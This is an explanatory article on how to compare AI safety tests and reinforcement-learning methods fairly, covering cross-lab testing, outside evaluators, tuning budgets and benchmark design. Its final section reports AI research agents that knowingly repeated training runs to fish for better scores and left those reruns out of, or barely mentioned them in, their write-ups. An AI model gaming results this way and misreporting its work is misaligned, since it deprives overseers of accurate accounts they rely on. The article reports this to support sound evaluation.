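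AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for all three claims at a rate of 1% but for none at 0.1%. Most models had 50 clean results on InjecAgent in the comparison above, which multiplies the odds of a 1% rate by 0.78. Kaur concludes that no benchmark of practical size can provide the needed evidence about very rare and catastrophic harms.

Using an attack that better separates dangerous models from safe ones helps more than adding prompts. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe responses to provide as much evidence about a 0.1% rate. An attack that works equally often on both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. These rates are illustrative.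 A tester would have to estimate the real ones on models already known to be safe or dangerous.

The calculations assume that the prompts are approximately independent. Kaur adds that the prompts must resemble real use and that the model must not simply have learned to pass the test. A lab that trains on scenarios close to its own test violates the last condition, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't help.

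### Labs that test each other's models

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic's tests placed the models in difficult simulated situations, often over long conversations. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than a Claude model. It also quoted Anthropic's argument for such exchanges, that designing these scenarios involves too many choices for one team to explore alone.

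When two labs run their tests on each other's models, they supply the missing half of the two-lab table. A lab has had little chance to train its model on a rival's private tests, so its scores on them are less likely to reflect tuning. But the tester's own model still has an advantage on those tests. Comparing Claude and o3 on Anthropic's tests alone would favour Claude, so a win for o3 is more convincing than a win for Claude would have been. A rival may also run an unfamiliar model with unsuitable settings, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

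### Outside evaluators and what they can publish

Independent teams have less reason to favour either side. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has invited outside groups to test models before release and let them use their own methods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which the nonprofit evaluator assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Having one team examine several companies in the same period removes some of the differences that arise when each lab tests only itself.

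Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators.

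Redacting an outside review can matter as much as blocking its publication. Anthropic could have blocked the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, but it removed nothing. That review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. The evaluators saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check how METR reached those conclusions.

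The company can also control what the evaluators investigate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

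Critics also question how independent these evaluators are. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

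Closer access helps with some questions more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, its access to the model and the number of queries it could make. Access to a model's internal layers was decisive for detecting when a developer had passed off the model's answer to a different input as its real response. For measuring whether a model treats two groups equally, more queries and larger auditors helped more than access did. Larger auditors were also better at detecting kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, while more access didn't always help. An outside team with ordinary access and a large budget can therefore check some claims well.

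The arrangements remove different parts of the confound:

| Who tests | Choice of tests | Tuning to the tests | Running and reporting the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival lab, with its own tests | The tested lab no longer chooses | Much less likely | A rival runs them, perhaps with unsuitable settings |
| An outside team, with its own private tests | Neither lab chooses | Much less likely | The team runs them, but the lab may limit what it publishes |
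| Embedded evaluators, reviewing the lab's tests | The lab still chooses | Still possible, but evaluators may be able to see it | Evaluators can check the work, but the lab can redact evidence |

None of these arrangements shows by itself that a particular technique works. A tester who receives only the finished model can't tell whether its safety score comes from the technique, from the other training data or from greater capability. Embedded evaluators have a better chance of finding out, but only if the lab has also trained the same model without the technique and lets them test that version.

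## How can methods from different labs be compared fairly?

A fair comparison between methods from two labs needs both methods on both labs' home suites, tuned with equal care.

### Crossing methods, suites and labs

The two-lab example near the start, in which X's lab reported a 20-point win on suite A and Y's lab reported a 15-point win on suite B, assumed equal tuning. Suppose instead that each lab tunes its own method better than the other lab's, and that both labs agree to run both methods on both suites. The invented results show X's lead over Y.

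| Who tunes and runs both methods | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| X's lab | +20 | −7 |
| Y's lab | +12 | −15 |

The mean of all four gaps is X's average lead, 2.5 points. The mean gap is 16 on suite A and −11 on suite B, and half the difference between them, 13.5, is the interaction between method and suite. The mean gap is 6.5 in X's lab and −1.5 in Y's, and half of that difference, 4, is the advantage a method gets from being in its inventors' hands. Together they make up the result that X's lab published:

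20 = 2.5 + 13.5 + 4

A lead that changes with the benchmark suite suggests that the method fits its home suite, while one that changes only with the lab suggests differences in tuning or code. If X's lab had done all the work alone, it would have correctly measured how X's lead changes between suites, but it would have put the average lead at 6.5 points.

Suppose two suites have ten tasks each. For each method and task, a lab tries 25 configurations once and then reruns the best one with 10 fresh seeds, which makes 35 runs. Two methods on all twenty tasks take 1,400 runs, or 2,800 if both labs run the full comparison. Trying each configuration with 10 seeds instead of one, and keeping the final reruns, would raise the total from 1,400 to 10,400.

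The computing time depends on the suite. Omi and colleagues needed about six GPU-hours per policy, so 1,400 runs like theirs would occupy a hundred GPUs for three or four days. Agarwal and colleagues estimate about four GPU-days per run for Atari, so the same design would take eight weeks on the same hundred GPUs. The number of runs also grows with the square of the number of labs. Five labs that each bring one method and one ten-task suite need 8,750 runs, even if only one of them does the testing.

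Ten seeds are enough to measure a large interaction. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points on every task, one lab's estimate of the interaction has a standard error of about 1 point. That error doesn't include chance variation in the search, since another 25 configurations might have produced a different winner. The design also doesn't measure what would happen on a third suite, and two suites of simulated robots may have the same gaps in what they test.

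### One base agent and one tuning budget

Putting every method inside the same agent removes most differences in code, as Ali Taïga and colleagues did when they added each exploration bonus to Rainbow. This takes little compute, but the result then depends on the agent. RND, for example, looked far more useful on Venture with PPO than with Rainbow. Repeating the comparison with a second base agent would reveal this dependence, but would double the compute. The approach also works only for methods that can be added to an agent as components, which excludes complete systems such as DreamerV3.

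Equal tuning budgets remove the advantage of having more tries, but they don't guarantee an equal search. A lab can search close to good values for its own method and give the baseline a range that excludes the baseline's good values. To check for this, Omi and colleagues counted how often a trial had at least one hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range, and compared the best 10% of trials with all trials. If the best trials are near an edge more often, better settings probably lie outside the range. This check needs no extra training. The median difference between the two groups was 0.1 percentage points, and the largest was 4.8, for CQL.

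They also scored each method by averaging the best quarter of its trials, which takes fewer runs than rerunning its best configuration with fresh seeds. On continuous control, the rankings from the two approaches agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94 on the IQM and 0.83 on the optimality gap. Skipping the reruns would cut the design above from 1,400 runs to 1,000. However, their searches usually had about 200 trials, and the best six of 25 would give a noisier average than the best fifty of 200.

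They recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, and a lab should report the number it used.

### One setting for every environment

Tuning separately for each environment is expensive, and it hides how much tuning a method needs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, instead require one setting to serve every environment. (They published it under a slightly different name, in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*.) It works as follows:

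1. Run every setting of every method a few times in every environment. Three runs can be enough.
2. Put the scores on a common scale, separately for each environment.
3. For each method, average the rescaled scores over all environments and keep the setting with the highest average.
4. Run that setting many more times in every environment, for example 100, and report the new scores.

For the second step, they pool the scores of all methods and settings in an environment and calculate

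normalised score = share of the scores in the pool that are lower than this one

A method that beats a quarter of the pool gets 0.25. The table shows invented normalised scores for one method with three settings.

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Tuning for each environment separately would lead to setting a for the first and setting c for the second, with reported scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Under the benchmark, setting b is used for both, and the reported scores are about 0.6 and 0.7.

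This scale needs no human or random reference score, but it depends on which methods are in the pool. Adding a weak method with many bad settings raises the other methods' scores, and may raise them more in some environments than in others. The scale also ignores the size of a lead, so a score ten times the runner-up's counts the same as one that is barely ahead.

To test the benchmark, Patterson and colleagues ran every setting of four methods, two with neural networks and two without, 250 times in six small environments. They treated these results as the truth and simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from them, then counted how many papers ranked the four methods in the wrong order. The table shows the error rate when the methods were tuned separately for each environment.

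| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Small samples are unreliable partly because many runs either succeed or fail outright. With one set of default settings on Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, about 70% of DQN's runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250. An average of three such runs mostly reflects how many of them happened to succeed.

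All 10,000 simulated papers got the overall order right with a single setting for all six environments and only three runs to choose it. Each would have taken 1,762 CPU-hours, compared with 2,208 for tuning separately in each environment with ten runs. This is impressive, but the two tests aren't equally hard. The new benchmark was judged on one order, averaged over the six environments, while the table counts errors in each environment separately. The new benchmark also used 250 final runs per environment. Its rankings within single environments were less consistent, which Patterson and colleagues accept as a consequence of so little tuning.

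The benchmark also showed that one of the neural-network methods was less reliable than it looked when tuned separately for each environment. With the single setting that worked best overall, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

Patterson and colleagues then used the benchmark to test whether DDPG needs the gradually drifting noise its inventors used. Later researchers had switched to ordinary noise without testing the change carefully. For each kind of noise, Patterson and colleagues tried 36 settings three times on each of 28 DeepMind Control tasks, then ran the best setting 30 times on each task, for a total of 3,864 runs. Drifting noise did better on only 10 of the 28 tasks, and there was no meaningful difference overall.

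Using one setting for all tasks removes the advantage of tuning to individual tasks, but a setting chosen on 28 DeepMind Control tasks is still tuned to that suite. Two labs could address this by choosing each method's setting on both labs' home suites together.

### Suites that nobody has tuned on

A held-out suite removes the benefit of tuning to the test, as long as labs look at its scores only once. If a lab revises its method after seeing the scores, it starts tuning to that suite too.

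Holding out part of a suite is a weaker version of the same idea. It is common on Atari, where labs tune on a few games and test on the rest. When Patterson and colleagues tuned four methods on two environments picked at random from six, the ranking of the methods varied widely between pairs, even with 100 runs of every setting. Settings that suited the chosen pair often failed badly on Lunar Lander. Two environments are very few, but the result suggests that a held-out test can rank methods partly by which tasks happened to be chosen for tuning.

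Programs can also generate new tasks, including tasks whose best possible score is known. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) first choose a formula for the lowest achievable cost, then derive an environment for which that formula is correct.

A one-dimensional case shows the idea. The agent pays s² + a² at each step, where s is the state and a its action, and later costs count for 0.9 times as much per step. Suppose the lowest total cost is to be 2s², plus a constant for random noise. One environment that makes this true is

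next state = 1.247s + a + noise

and the best action is −0.802s. Left alone, the state grows by about a quarter at each step, while the best action shrinks it to 0.445s. The cost now is 1.643s², the discounted future cost is 0.9 × 2 × (0.445s)², or 0.357s², and the two add up to 2s² as planned.

The team built simulated robot arms and vehicles this way and tested five standard methods. The table shows each method's average excess cost as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, so 0 would be perfect.

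| Method | Arm, varied starts | Arm, same start | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 |
| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 |

An ordinary benchmark would show only that PPO did best on the vehicle. Comparing PPO with the known optimum shows that its cost is still about 17 times the lowest possible.

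A known optimum fixes the scale of the scores, but it does not correct for differences in tuning or for how methods interact with the test setup. PPO and A2C had substantially more training on the vehicle than the other methods. On the arm, changing only the starting position moves TD3 from first to last, although its lead over PPO with varied starts is within the noise. These environments also use quadratic costs and simple random noise, so success on them may not carry over to Atari or a real robot.

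Neutral testers have no method of their own to favour, but they may run an unfamiliar one badly. Omi and colleagues, who had invented none of the ten methods they tested, tried to avoid this. When Diffusion Policy, an imitation method that builds its actions by gradually removing noise, came out near the bottom, they tripled its training time and saw little improvement. They warn that their result applies to this method trained from scratch on each dataset, not to related techniques inside large pretrained robot models. Few labs will use nearly a million GPU-hours, as they did, to test other people's methods this carefully.

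### Archives of past runs

A public archive of runs saves researchers from rerunning a baseline or copying its score from an old paper. Open RL Benchmark, an archive by Huang and colleagues, holds nearly 25,000 runs that took about 72,000 hours in total. Each run is stored with its full settings, software versions, seed and the command that started it. For runs from the CleanRL library, a tool prints the commands to rebuild the software and repeat the run.

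Cleanba, which presents a system for training on many machines, shows why a shared archive of runs is useful. It needed earlier results for a method called IMPALA as a comparison, but the original code was no longer maintained, and later teams had shared only smoothed curves, on a set of games that didn't quite match the usual 57. Cleanba had to rerun the baselines, and then added those runs to the archive for others to use.

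However, an archived baseline keeps whatever settings its contributor chose, so downloading one does not remove a tuning advantage.

JumpStart goes further because it includes the score and settings of every trial in each search. A lab with a budget of 25 trials can use the formula from Dodge and colleagues to estimate what each baseline would have scored with 25 trials, then compare its own method with that estimate. The estimate is only approximate where the search was not random, and Omi and colleagues partly used a search that learns from earlier trials.

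### The case for explaining instead of ranking

Jordan and colleagues doubt that researchers have enough compute to run better benchmark comparisons. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on fourteen small environments to establish the true scores, then simulated evaluations with 10 to 1,000 seeds. They conclude that a general benchmark needs at least 100 seeds per algorithm in each environment before its confidence intervals can be trusted. Even then, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1.

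A stricter version guards against weights that happen to favour one algorithm. It weights the environments to make the best choice of algorithm look as bad as possible. Identifying the top algorithm under these weights could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm wins in every environment. In the crossed design above, using 100 final seeds would raise the number of runs from 1,400 to 5,000, and using 1,000 would raise it to 41,000.

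The two papers, which share two authors, are compatible. The benchmark needed only three runs to choose a setting, but the final comparison used 250.

Jordan and colleagues want the main evidence for a method to be experiments that explain why it works, with benchmarks used to check that the idea holds up elsewhere. In their survey, only 35% of the empirical papers included such an experiment. Their example compares two ways of exploring a small grid of four rooms. One gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and the other restarts it in places it has rarely visited. They measured how close each agent came to the best behaviour in every square, rather than only which scored higher. Restarts improved behaviour over more of the grid than the bonus did, and about as much as starting at random squares did. From this, a researcher can predict that restarts will help most where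 parts of an environment are hard to reach, provided the simulator allows restarts.

A grid of four rooms is also a favoured test, and counting visits to each state is easy there but hard on Atari. The argument about compute is also weaker when the performance gap is large. Thirty seeds were enough to show that MBPO and ALM fail on DeepMind's Hopper. But contests alone would not have shown how to fix MBPO, which Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did through targeted experiments.

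### Methods built for one kind of task

Most of these remedies favour generality, which a user with only one kind of task may not need. Requiring the same settings for every task can also rule out useful tuning for individual tasks. For ACT, the learning rate is the most influential setting overall, but Omi and colleagues found that the number of actions it plans at once matters more on several tasks, including one in a simulated kitchen.

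The defence is reasonable if a lab says in advance which kind of task its method is for, tests it on new tasks of that kind, and tunes the baselines for those tasks too. If a lab names its speciality only afterwards, it can pick the tasks it won on. It also helps to report scores both with tuning for each task and with one setting for all tasks. The drop between the two scores shows how much the method depends on tuning that the user would have to repeat. In Patterson and colleagues' experiments, this drop was sometimes almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

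### What AI research agents change

AI agents could take over much of the labour in a crossed comparison, such as repairing old code, adapting it to another suite and running the searches. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents now make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify. Repeating an archived run is one such task, because the expected score is already recorded. The 1,400 training runs would still need the same computing time.

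However, the agents' reports need checking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. It also slowed training, and at equal running time the legitimate part of the method achieved 15%. Fable's technique brought no improvement.

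The records show that both models knowingly repeated nearly identical training runs to raise their best score by chance. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A human lab can do this too, but an agent can do it faster and at any hour. The result may soon be out of date, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on related abilities. A more capable agent would not necessarily report its failed runs more fully, so a fair comparison needs a complete log that the agent can't edit and a final test that it can't query.

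AI agents can also search for high scores on a suite much more intensively than people do, as Anthropic's automated researchers did. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite parts of SAC, PPO and DQN separately for each task, and kept the best-scoring versions. Scores rose on all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with a median gain of 39.8% for SAC.

Much of that gain came from a weak starting point. On nine tasks, the search produced a median gain of 20.1% over the team's own version of SAC. When the team repeated the search from strong public versions, the median gain was 2.6%. The table shows four of the nine tasks.

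| Task | Own SAC | Own SAC after search | Public SAC | Public SAC after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Ant (Gym) | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Cheetah run (DeepMind) | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Walker run (DeepMind) | 488 | 586 | 753 | 773 |

Even after the search, the team's own version performed worse on all four than public code that had not been through a search, though it performed better on the other five. A paper with only the first two columns could have reported a 78% gain on HalfCheetah without showing that the improved program was still worse than the public code.

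The team used three seeds for nearly all of these scores, which is very few after such a search. On one task, in which a robot arm picks up and places an object, the average return rose 141-fold. The three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so the whole gain came from one run.

Some evidence suggests that the search found programs that help on more than a single task. Li and colleagues tested four of the winning programs on eight other robot tasks each. Three improved performance on most of their eight tasks, while the fourth, which relied on fixed step counts, improved it on only two. All of these tasks came from Gym and DeepMind Control, the suites where the programs had been developed.

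The search also took less compute than one might expect. Fully training 230 candidate programs would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, but the team dropped weak candidates after short runs and needed about 87. With a search that small, a lab could give the baseline the same search as its own method. Li and colleagues came close to doing this with SAC and PPO on Gym's Hopper. SAC led by 2,475 to 1,920 before the search, and PPO led by 3,526 to 2,781 after it. This comparison still isn't settled, because SAC's three final runs had a standard deviation of 862, larger than PPO's lead of 745.
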